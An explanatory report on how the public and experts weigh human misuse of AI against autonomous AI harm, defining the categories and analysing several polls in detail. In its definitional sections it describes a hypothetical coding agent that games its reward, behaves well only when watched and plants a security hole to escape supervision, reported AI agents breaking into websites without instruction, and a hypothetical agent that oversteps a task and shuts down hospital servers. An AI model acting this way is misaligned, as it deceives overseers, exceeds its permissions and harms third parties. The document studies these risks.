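# Human misuse or autonomous AI: what the public and experts believe would cause an AI disaster

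## What counts as misuse and what counts as AI acting on its own

Pollsters and academics ask the public, AI researchers, security specialists and forecasters whether the danger of an AI disaster lies in people who use AI to do harm or in AI systems that do harm without anyone telling them to. Most of the surveys of the public come from the United States. The answers matter for policy because the two dangers call for different precautions. For example, keeping powerful systems away from criminals does little to stop a system that does harm on its own.

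Survey questions have to be short, so they use everyday terms such as "misuse" or "rogue AI". Specialists have defined these ideas at length, and their definitions do not always match.

### Misuse

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, calls this "malicious use". The category includes scams, blackmail, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

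*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. The condition about the developer's intent suits a company that has to police its customers, but it excludes some harms that are misuse in the ordinary sense of the word. For example, if a government built its own AI system to hunt down dissidents, the harm would not count as misuse because the government, as the developer, intended it.

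Studies differ on whether war counts as misuse. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) includes wars that AI causes or worsens among misuse disasters, while a 2020 survey of AI risk specialists listed war separately from misuse among its five catastrophe scenarios. Someone who expects AI to cause a nuclear war would therefore be counted as expecting misuse under the first classification but not the second.

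### Autonomous AI harm and misalignment

Autonomous AI harm, or "rogue AI" in everyday language, is harm from an AI system's own actions that no human intended or ordered. It has become a practical matter with the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four incidents in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being instructed to. In the headline case, the agent had been assigned a simple data retrieval task.

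Specialists more often speak of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Misalignment is a condition of the system that can lead to autonomous AI harm, and Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity. They add that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system that does what its owner intends can still be misaligned with everyone else.

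Shah and colleagues describe two ways in which a system could acquire the wrong goal. In specification gaming, the training rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the training is consistent with several goals, the system learns one its makers did not want, and the difference appears only in new situations.

Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example that combines the two. Developers train a system to write software and reward it according to how many of its code changes go live. The system learns to get changes deployed rather than to write good code. While human programmers review its work, it behaves much as if good code were its goal, but takes shortcuts where they are unlikely to notice. The developers come to trust it and give it more permissions and less supervision. It then releases a change containing a security hole that lets it later deploy code nobody checks.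 No outsider has attacked the system and no user has asked for harm. As of April 2025, Shah and colleagues knew of some cases of goal misgeneralisation, but none that had produced long-term goals.

The fear that people will misuse obedient AI is different in kind from the fear that AI will disobey. Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, and might make it worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants something terrible. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

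### Accidents and structural causes

A question that offers only misuse and rogue AI leaves out two other classes of cause. One is accidents, where harm comes from an error that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues, who call these cases mistakes, give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes an outage by overloading it. They consider it relatively implausible that a mistake could by itself lead to severe harm, partly because defences built to withstand deliberate attackers should also stop mistakes. That judgement concerns harm on the scale of humanity, but a survey respondent may be thinking of a smaller disaster, such as a city without electricity.

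Accidents and autonomous AI harm are hard to tell apart, because in both an AI system may act and no human wants the result. Shah and colleagues separate them by what the system "knew", in a very broad sense. If the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, where it could in principle be detected, they call it misalignment. If the reason lies in circumstances the system had no information about, they call it a mistake. A chatbot that jokes about death has made a mistake if it had no information that the user was at a funeral. A program that turns down loan applicants because they belong to a minority is misaligned by this test, though hardly anyone would call it rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues group the cases differently, putting both ordinary unreliability and the loss of human control over AI under "malfunctions".

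A structural cause is a condition, such as an arms race or commercial rivalry, that makes harm more likely whoever takes the final step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding this category because discussions of misuse and accidents tend to cover only the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the First World War. Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped cause the war, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

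Their AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis. The fighting need not involve any AI. Shah and colleagues class a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

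### Who acts, and whether the harm was intended

Much of the confusion comes from treating actor and intent as one question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists them as separate dimensions of a risk. So does *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks that other writers have described. Combining the two dimensions gives four categories.

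| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **A human acts** | Misuse: a hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure | Accident: engineers switch off a self-driving car's emergency brake, and the car kills someone |
| **An AI system acts** | Autonomous AI harm: a coding agent plants a security hole so that it can escape supervision | Accident: an agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes an outage |

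Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional when the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the term can apply to software whether or not it has a mind. The incidents at OpenAI belong in the lower row, since no human ordered the break-ins. It is less clear which column they belong in, because breaking in served the agents' task, but whether any damage was an expected outcome depends on how each agent worked.

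Structural causes have no cell of their own in the table because they can underlie cases in any of the four. The table's car example is a real case from 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The death can look like the result of a machine's error, a human decision or market pressure, depending on how far back one traces the causes.

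Specialists also have trouble sorting risks into these two categories. In the 2026 version of their database, Slattery and colleagues drew 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Among those they could classify, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. About a fifth fitted neither category, because the risk arose from the interaction between human and machine or because the source document left the actor unclear. These figures count the risks people have written about and don't measure how likely they are. Slattery and colleagues also concede that assigning each risk to a human or an AI source simplifies cases in which both contribute. Chin similarly describes a wide spectrum of autonomy between a human using a tool and a machine acting independently.

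### An example: the hospital network

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions apply. A criminal rents an AI agent from a company and tells it only to copy the payroll files of a firm that handles billing for hospitals. The agent breaks into the firm's network, finds a password that also works on a hospital's network, and uses it to get in there. To keep administrators from locking it out, it shuts down the servers they rely on. The hospital loses access to its patient records and starts turning ambulances away.

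A respondent could fairly blame the criminal, who decided to use AI for a break-in, since the hospital would have been unaffected without that decision. But under a strict reading, the definition of misuse covers only the theft, because the criminal wanted payroll files and may not have expected what happened at the hospital.

Another respondent could blame the agent, because nobody ordered it to enter the hospital's network or shut anything down, which fits the definition of autonomous AI harm. As described, the shutdown was a step towards the agent's goal, so the case belongs in the lower left cell. If the agent had mistaken the servers for spare copies, the case would be an accident and belong one cell to the right. Patients would notice no difference, and news reports might never establish which had happened.

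Blaming the company is just as reasonable. It released an agent that would break into a computer on request and had no effective limit on how far it would go. The release was a human decision with an unintended result, like the decision about the brake. If the company had skipped safety tests because a rival was about to launch a similar product, there would also be a structural cause, the kind Bengio and colleagues call a "race to the bottom".

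These answers are compatible. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. They expect many real cases to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described an attack similar to the hospital case, which it named JadePuffer. It was a ransomware attack, in which the attacker locks up a victim's data and demands payment. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) presented the attack as planned and executed entirely by an AI agent, with no human directing it. According to ITPro, however, Sysdig's director of threat research clarified that a human had organised the operation. Silicon Canals, drawing on a TechCrunch report, said that this person chose the target, provided the servers that controlled the attack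 and supplied login credentials. On those accounts JadePuffer was misuse, even though software performed the technical steps, because the agent carried out a crime that somebody wanted, whereas the invented agent went beyond its instructions. Someone who read only Constantin's headline could still cite JadePuffer as proof that AI now attacks people on its own.

### How surveys ask, and what they ask about

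Researchers ask people about these dangers in three main formats. In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one danger from a list. In a separate-rating question, they rate each danger by itself, so they can say they are worried about all of them. In an open-ended question, they answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers into categories. The format alone can change the result. Suppose that 100 people are all very worried about both misuse and rogue AI, and that 60 of them find misuse slightly more worrying. In a forced choice between the two, misuse will lead by 60 to 40. On separate rating scales that stop at "very worried", the two will tie. Neither result is wrong, but the forced choice doesn't show how worried people are about the danger they did not pick, and the ratings don't show which danger worries them more. The results of an open-ended question depend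 heavily on how researchers sort the answers. For example, they could put "someone will lose control of it" under misuse, rogue AI or accident.

Surveys also differ in whether they measure how worried people are about a danger, how likely they think it is (which survey researchers call expectancy) or how severe they think the harm would be. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and the more probable of two harms can be the less severe. For example, a respondent might see a 90% chance of an AI-assisted fraud that ruins 1,000 people and a 1% chance of a runaway system that ruins a million. The fraud is far more likely, but the runaway system is far more severe and has the larger expected toll: 10,000 victims (0.01 × 1,000,000) against 900 (0.9 × 1,000). Worry need not follow any of these figures, and the same person may worry more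 about the fraud because it could happen to a parent next week.

What would *cause* an AI disaster is a different question again, because it assumes the disaster happens. Someone who puts the chance of any such disaster at one in a thousand can still be confident that, if one happened, a person would have caused it.

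## Polls that make people choose between the two dangers

The most direct evidence on how the public ranks misuse against rogue AI comes from one question in an American telephone poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Interviewers asked adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of those asked, 52% chose human use and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

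Quinnipiac, a university in Connecticut, dials random landline and mobile numbers and has live interviewers ask the questions, according to its March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population by region, gender, age, education, race and party identification, according to a July release (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). For the September poll, it interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

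More people chose human use, even though rogue agents were in the news at the time and might have seemed the greater danger. Claims Journal mentions a spate of security breaches, including one in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unknown how much the news changed people's answers, because Quinnipiac's summary of its March findings doesn't compare the two dangers.

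### What the two answers cover

Quinnipiac's release words one answer as "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", which is close to the definition of misuse. The answer about autonomous agents is broader than the definition of autonomous AI harm, which requires that no human intended or ordered the harm. A respondent thinking of the JadePuffer ransomware attack, in which a criminal sent out an agent that then worked alone, could pick either answer. Someone worried about an agent blacking out a city by mistake would probably choose the answer about agents, although specialists would call the blackout an accident. The question doesn't cover arms races or commercial pressure.

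Some respondents may also have had only a vague idea of what an AI agent is. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% of adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". People already understand that humans can do harm, which may have led more of them to choose human use, though the poll didn't test this.

The question doesn't specify which humans, either. Some people may have pictured terrorists and others the heads of AI companies, in whom 74% of the same sample had little or no trust. The question also doesn't give a date or a scale for the harm. Respondents could easily have been thinking of the frauds and fake videos that already exist, although "humanity" suggests something very large.

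### Whether the lead could be due to chance

The 3.5-point margin applies to a single percentage. The gap between two answers to the same question has a wider margin, because a respondent who switches from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other. If *p* is the share choosing human use, *q* the share choosing agents and *m* the published margin, the margin on the gap is approximately

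2*m* × √(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)

With *p* = 0.52, *q* = 0.33 and *m* = 3.5 points, this gives 7 × √0.814, or about 6.3 points. The gap is 19 points, so a reasonable range for the true gap is 13 to 25 points. Random sampling error is therefore a very poor explanation for the lead.

The published margin of error already accounts for weighting. A simple random sample of 1,202 people would have a margin of about 2.8 points. The published margin is larger because of the design effect, the precision a survey loses through weighting and other departures from simple random sampling. The 1,202 interviews give about as much precision as 780 from a simple random sample.

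It is less certain that a majority of Americans would choose human use. Quinnipiac describes 52% as over half of Americans, which is true of the sample, but the range for the whole population is 48.5% to 55.5%. Human use has a clear majority among the 85% of the sample who chose one of the two dangers, at about 61% (52 divided by 85), with a range of roughly 57% to 65%. The 61% figure is better for comparing the two fears, but the 52% figure better describes the public because about one adult in seven picked neither.

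Even if all 12% without an opinion had chosen agents, agents would have reached 45%, still 7 points behind. These calculations don't cover errors from other sources, such as the wording of the question or differences between people who answer pollsters' calls and people who don't.

Quinnipiac's summary gives only national totals for this question, but Americans differ in how much they worry about AI in general. In the March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, as were 44% of women and 32% of men. Age made less difference, with 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers very concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar political divide, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned about that outcome in 2026.

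We can't infer from these figures which groups chose agents, because Democrats could be more worried than Republicans about both dangers and still rank them in the same order. Breakdowns of the September question would also be much less precise than the totals. For a group that makes up half the sample, such as men, the margin of error on the gap would be about 9 points. The gap among men would have to differ from the gap among women by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

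### Why most people can also fear for human survival

In the same September poll, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In total, 73% were very or somewhat concerned, more than twice the 33% who chose autonomous agents as the greater worry.

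The two results are compatible because the survival question does not specify how the threat would arise. The 73% can therefore include people who worry more about human misuse than about rogue AI. A respondent who expects terrorists to use AI to design a virus can say both that AI threatens human survival and that human use is the greater concern. So can a respondent who fears both that virus and a runaway system, but fears the virus slightly more.

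Many people must have answered this way. The 52% who chose human use and the 73% who are concerned about survival add up to 125%, so at least 25% of adults, or nearly half of those who chose human use, belong to both groups. If concern about survival were as common among those who chose human use as among adults in general, the overlap would be about 38% of adults.

The same method shows that at least 40% of adults are concerned about survival but did not choose agents. Some of them may see rogue AI as a serious but secondary danger, while others may think of extinction only as something humans would do with AI. The poll cannot distinguish these two groups because it did not ask how concerned people were about autonomous agents alone.

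At the other end, a quarter of the sample had little or no concern about human survival. Since 85% named one danger as the greater concern, at least a tenth must have named one despite having little or no fear for survival. They may have been thinking of lesser harms, or they may simply have answered the question they were asked. Either way, the 52% includes people who do not expect a catastrophe.

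### Other either-or questions

Few pollsters appear to have made people choose between misuse and autonomous AI, in the United States or elsewhere, so for now the ranking rests largely on one question, asked once, in one country. Several polls have posed similar forced choices, and their results help show whether a 19-point gap is large.

In September, Quinnipiac also asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation was more important. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, covered in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help.

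| Quinnipiac's choice | More common answer | Less common answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which matters more (September 2026) | Safety: 81% | Staying at the forefront of innovation: 14% | 67 points |
| AI's effect on humanity (earlier poll) | Will threaten it: 54% | Will help it: 31% | 23 points |
| AI's effect on daily life (September 2026) | More harm than good: 53% | More good than harm: 34% | 19 points |
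| Which concerns you more (September 2026) | Humans using AI to do harm: 52% | Autonomous AI agents doing harm: 33% | 19 points |

By this standard, Americans are divided over which danger is worse. They lean towards human use about as strongly as they lean towards saying AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, and far less strongly than they put safety before innovation. The similarity between the first two results is a coincidence and doesn't mean that the same people gave both answers.

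Another kind of forced choice limits people to a few items from a longer list. In 2023, YouGov asked respondents to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. About 17% chose AI, while 55% chose nuclear war and 38% climate change. The list did not separate AI misuse from rogue AI, so the results do not directly show which of the two people fear more. They do show that a danger can look smaller when people can choose only a few. When YouGov asked about AI alone that year, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a figure of 51.5% for the same question, also asked in 2023.

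Part of that difference arises because one question was about likelihood and the other was about concern. The limit on how many causes people could pick must also matter, because a person can be concerned about AI and still consider three other causes more likely. Likewise, the share of people who worry about autonomous agents could be much higher than the 33% who put them first in the Quinnipiac poll.

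A forced choice can also build an assumption into the question. Quinnipiac's question assumes that respondents are concerned about at least one of the two dangers, and anyone who wasn't had to say so unprompted. YouGov checked whether a similar assumption had distorted its own results. Its first poll on AI and the end of humanity followed questions about pausing AI development, which mentioned fears of profound risks. A second poll listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, so respondents didn't have to accept that AI could end humanity. Concern about AI was almost identical in the two polls. This is mildly reassuring about Quinnipiac's question, though YouGov measured concern about a single danger, not a choice between two.

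### What a forced choice can and cannot show

Making people choose between two issues shows which they rank higher, which separate ratings often don't. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked about each goal separately, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish AI guardrails, and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents rank competition with China against AI safety. When polls make Americans choose between misuse and autonomous AI, more put misuse first.

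However, the order does not show how strongly people feel. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said in the release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. The question does not support "much", because the 19-point gap would be the same if every respondent had only a slight preference. Claims Journal printed O'Neill's comment without the 52% and 33% figures, so its readers could not tell that a third of the sample had chosen the other answer.

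Quinnipiac's health question from March gives some idea of how a middle option might have changed the September results. Interviewers asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of the three options offered, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. Without the combination option, the poll would have missed the view that most people held. The subject is very different, and combining two sources of advice is more attractive than worrying about two dangers. Still, many respondents in September might have answered "both equally" if an interviewer had offered it.

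The published results have no separate category for people who insisted on "both", so they may be among the 12% without an opinion. Only about 2% gave no answer on the survival question, where people could rate one threat without comparing it with another. People seem to have found it harder to rank the dangers than to express concern, although the word "agents" may have contributed to the difference.

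People may be more concerned about the danger they think is less likely. Someone might think misuse is far more likely but still choose agents, because a criminal can be caught and a system that has escaped control perhaps cannot. Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, so the 52% does not show how many Americans believe that humans would cause an AI disaster.

People who choose misuse can still care how companies build and control their systems. In the September poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since 52% chose human use, at least 38% of adults both put misuse first and supported the standards, which is nearly three quarters of those who chose human use. Quinnipiac also found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate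 their safety. In a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, more people likewise wanted to slow development than stop it. Standards and slower development could reduce either danger, so support for them does not measure how much people fear rogue AI. But given that support, the 52% alone is weak evidence that the public wants governments to pursue criminals and leave the technology as it is.

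## Polls that rate each danger separately

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a September 2026 CBS News poll. Even more worry about a second danger, which appears to be people using the models to do harm. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the dangers that same month, the order was the same, but autonomous AI looked like a much smaller concern, with only a third choosing it.

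The format probably accounts for much of the difference, because people who worry about both dangers could say so to CBS but had to pick one for Quinnipiac. The wording may also have mattered, since CBS asked about AI harming people and Quinnipiac asked about harm to humanity, which is a more extreme outcome. The order alone doesn't show how large the lead is, because "even more" could mean 2 points or 30.

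Some polls that rate each danger separately don't distinguish human misuse from autonomous AI. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 American adults for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking of secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The hacking figure doesn't specify who does the hacking, so respondents could have been thinking of criminals with an AI tool or of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

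### How likely and how risky Germans think each danger is

A German survey helps explain why misuse leads, because it measured likelihood and risk separately. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people from an online pool, who resembled the German population in age, gender, education, employment and region. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements that began "In 10 years, AI" and ended with phrases such as "is misused by criminals" or "can no longer be controlled by humans". They rated the likelihood of each on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". They used similar scales for how risky the outcome would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it.

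Brauner and colleagues converted the six positions into scores from −100 to +100. If the positions are evenly spaced, the scores are −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100, with 40 points between neighbouring positions. Zero lies between the third and fourth positions, so respondents could not choose it.

The published scores are average answers, not shares of respondents, even though they have percent signs. An expectancy of 67.7% for criminal misuse means that the average answer was a little above the fifth of the six positions, not that 67.7% of Germans expect it. The scores also don't show whether people agreed with each other. An average of 20 could come from a sample in which everyone marked the fourth position, or from one in which 60% marked the highest and 40% the lowest (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20).

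| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Expectancy | Personal risk | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −66.1 |
| supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −50.6 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −33.5 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 25.9 | 39.8 | −43.5 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −50.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −45.8 |
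| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | 39.3 | −42.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −43.4 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | 12.7 | 34.7 | −19.7 |

Misuse by criminals had the highest risk score and the most negative rating of all 71 statements. It scored 49.6 points higher than loss of human control on expectancy (67.7 vs. 18.1), or about one and a quarter steps on the six-point scale, but only 11.2 points higher on risk (68.4 vs. 57.2), or just over a quarter of a step.

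The gap in risk is small enough that chance could explain most of it. With 15 statements each, 1,100 people produce about 232 ratings per statement. Across all statements, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) was 66.7 points for expectancy and 56.4 for risk. If the answers to these two statements varied about as much, and *s* is the standard deviation, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

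1.96 × *s* × √(2/232)

This gives margins of about 12 points for expectancy and 10 for risk. The gap in expectancy is four times its margin, so Germans almost certainly thought criminal misuse more likely. The gap in risk barely exceeds its margin, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points.

### Whether likelihood explains the difference

Taken at face value, these scores show that Germans see the two dangers as differing mainly in likelihood. Expectancy scores were more spread out than risk scores overall, which could explain part of the contrast, but adjusting for this makes little difference. Average expectancy ran from −46.3, for AI helping us to have better relationships, to 68.9, for AI driving cars. Average risk ran from −22.5 to 68.4. The gap between misuse and loss of control covers 43% of the expectancy range and 12% of the risk range.

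However, the two statements describe events of very different sizes. The statement about criminals is true if even one fraudster uses a chatbot, and scammers have already used AI to clone a child's voice and ask the parents for money, as Travis M. recounts in *Study Report*. Loss of human control sounds like a change in AI as a whole. Most respondents would probably have said that it hadn't happened yet, and it may never happen.

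So the 50-point gap doesn't show that Germans think criminals are more likely than uncontrolled AI to cause a catastrophe. None of the 71 statements describes criminals using AI to kill large numbers of people, which would have been a fairer comparison with AI destroying humanity.

The same mismatch appears in a YouGov survey of Americans about technology in general, in which 76% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effects on government surveillance and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Surveillance is a familiar use of technology by people, while extinction is about the worst possible outcome, and people could also cause it by starting a nuclear war. The 35-point gap is therefore weak evidence of whether Americans fear people or machines more.

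On average, Germans leaned towards expecting AI to become uncontrollable within ten years. The expectancy for this statement was 18.1, which is on the "will happen" side of the scale and slightly above the average for all 71 statements. They leaned against expecting AI to consider humans a threat (−11.6) or to destroy humanity (−19.8) in that time.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Americans may be more pessimistic about extinction, or they may only have answered a question that is easier to say yes to. A person could believe that AI *could* destroy humanity one day and still mark "will not happen" for the next ten years.

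### Why the risk scores don't measure severity

AI destroying humanity scored 42.3 on risk, below AI destroying many jobs (48.7) and well below AI determining warfare (66.4). On the scale from negative to positive, respondents rated it about the same as AI leading to personal loneliness, and much less negatively than misuse by criminals. Hardly anyone can believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than loneliness, so respondents can't have been rating how bad each outcome would be if it happened. It is therefore doubtful that the small gap in risk between misuse and loss of control means people consider them almost equally severe.

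Respondents may have given lower risk scores to some outcomes because they didn't believe in them, but they didn't do so consistently. Across the 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant correlation between how likely people thought an outcome was and how risky (0.15) or how positive or negative (0.05) they found it. For example, Germans thought AI unlikely to administer justice (−28.7) but gave it one of the highest risk scores (64.6). But an AI judge is easy to imagine, and people may take outcomes that sound like science fiction less seriously than ones that are merely unlikely.

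Haste is another possible reason. Each participant gave 75 ratings (15 statements on five scales) and answered questions about their background and personality. Half finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments.

Respondents were also rating *personal* risk, and they might feel more exposed to fraud than to a runaway AI system that threatens everyone. The survey had a separate scale for harm to society, but Brauner and colleagues left it out of their analysis because the two scales were so closely correlated (0.928). The dangers would therefore have ranked much the same on either scale.

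Asked to pick the main focus for governing AI, 45.3% of the survey's respondents chose human control and supervision, while 13.0% chose transparency, the second most popular answer. Supervision can restrain criminals as well as AI systems, so this result doesn't show that respondents consider rogue AI the greater danger. But a policymaker who saw only the 50-point gap in expectancy might not have guessed that human control would be the top priority.

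### Sixteen concerns side by side

A study by the website Clearer Thinking suggests that misuse keeps its lead when people rate large-scale human uses of AI, so thoughts of petty crime may not be the only reason for that lead. In October 2025, Travis M. and colleagues asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They recruited participants through an online platform, so the sample represents Americans less reliably than Quinnipiac's.

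AI misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. The definition of authoritarian control covered regimes or other powerful entities using AI for surveillance and suppression "on a massive scale". This is misuse in the ordinary sense, on a far larger scale than defrauding one family. Similarly, in the German ratings, AI supervising people's private lives scored almost exactly as high on risk as misuse by criminals. The German statement didn't specify who would be watching, but respondents probably thought of a government or a company.

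The concerns closest to autonomous AI harm ranked lower. Handing more and more control to AI came seventh and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every domain, came thirteenth. Both were clearly behind the top three. Of the concerns below those three, only job losses, in fourth place, had a 95% confidence interval that overlapped with theirs. But many of the lower concerns had intervals that overlapped with each other, so superintelligence could easily have come a few places higher or lower in another sample.

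None of the 16 concerns is a clean measure of the fear of rogue AI:

- **Handing over control** is something people do by choice. One of the examples was advertising agencies letting AI decide which advertisements to run.
- **Superintelligence** appeared as a "hypothetical scenario", which may have encouraged participants to discount it. The longer description, which only half of them saw, also mentioned that one person in control of a superintelligence might control the world. Someone worried about that person would be worried about a human.
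- **Autonomous weapons**, which came sixth under the name "slaughterbots", choose their own targets, but people build them and send them out.
- **Concentration of power**, in fifth place, is about individuals, companies or governments that monopolise advanced AI. It could come about without anyone intending harm.

Superintelligence ranked low, but it still averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other item except the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer. This fits the CBS result.

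The study also shows that people who worry more about human misuse of AI tend to worry more about AI acting on its own. All 16 concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so a participant who was more worried than average about scams was likely to be more worried than average about superintelligence. A single underlying factor, roughly a person's general level of concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Some of this may be because some participants tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Even so, the two groups in a forced-choice poll could consist largely of people who have similar worries but rank them slightly differently.

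Groups differed only modestly in how much they worried about each danger. Travis M. found no noteworthy link between any demographic trait and the top three concerns. People who described themselves as more spiritual were somewhat more worried about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20) and autonomous weapons (0.25). Travis M. tentatively suggests that a disposition towards moral or existential questions might play a part.

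Participants were also much more worried about society than about themselves. At the start of the study, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Polls about personal risk, such as the German survey, may therefore show less worry overall than polls about risk to people or humanity.

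The researchers tested whether more detail would raise concern. About half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each danger, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence warned that losing control of it could end all life on Earth. Across all 16 dangers, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 on the five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. This makes it less likely that superintelligence ranked low only because participants didn't know what it was, but the average could hide a larger effect on one of the dangers.

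### An American baseline from 2018

The ranking predates today's chatbots. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent rated five problems, chosen at random, so about 770 people rated each one. Respondents estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, choosing from seven answers labeled with percentages. They also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage the problem carefully, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

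In 2018, respondents also considered problems from human uses of AI more likely than AI's own failures. The problems fell into three groups by perceived likelihood. The top group included AI-enhanced cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation, along with data privacy. Respondents rated the second group about 7% less likely on average. It included "value alignment", the problem of making AI act in line with human values. They rated the third group, which included "critical AI systems failures", or accidents in military systems or vital infrastructure, another 5% less likely.

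As in Germany, the dangers differed more in rated likelihood than in the other measure, which here was importance. Respondents rated the second group only slightly less important than the first, and the third about as important as the second. All 13 problems averaged between 2 and 3 on importance.

But the gaps in likelihood were much smaller than in the German survey. The German gap between criminal misuse and loss of control was a quarter of the 200-point scale, while the American gaps were roughly 7% and 12%. One reason may be that Zhang and Dafoe asked whether each problem would affect large numbers of people, so a single fraud wouldn't count. The value alignment question also described a fairly ordinary harm, in which an AI system unintentionally goes against its users' values while doing its job, for example by physically injuring people. Misuse seems to lead by less when the dangers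 are closer in size. This explanation is tentative because the surveys also differed in country, year and type of scale.

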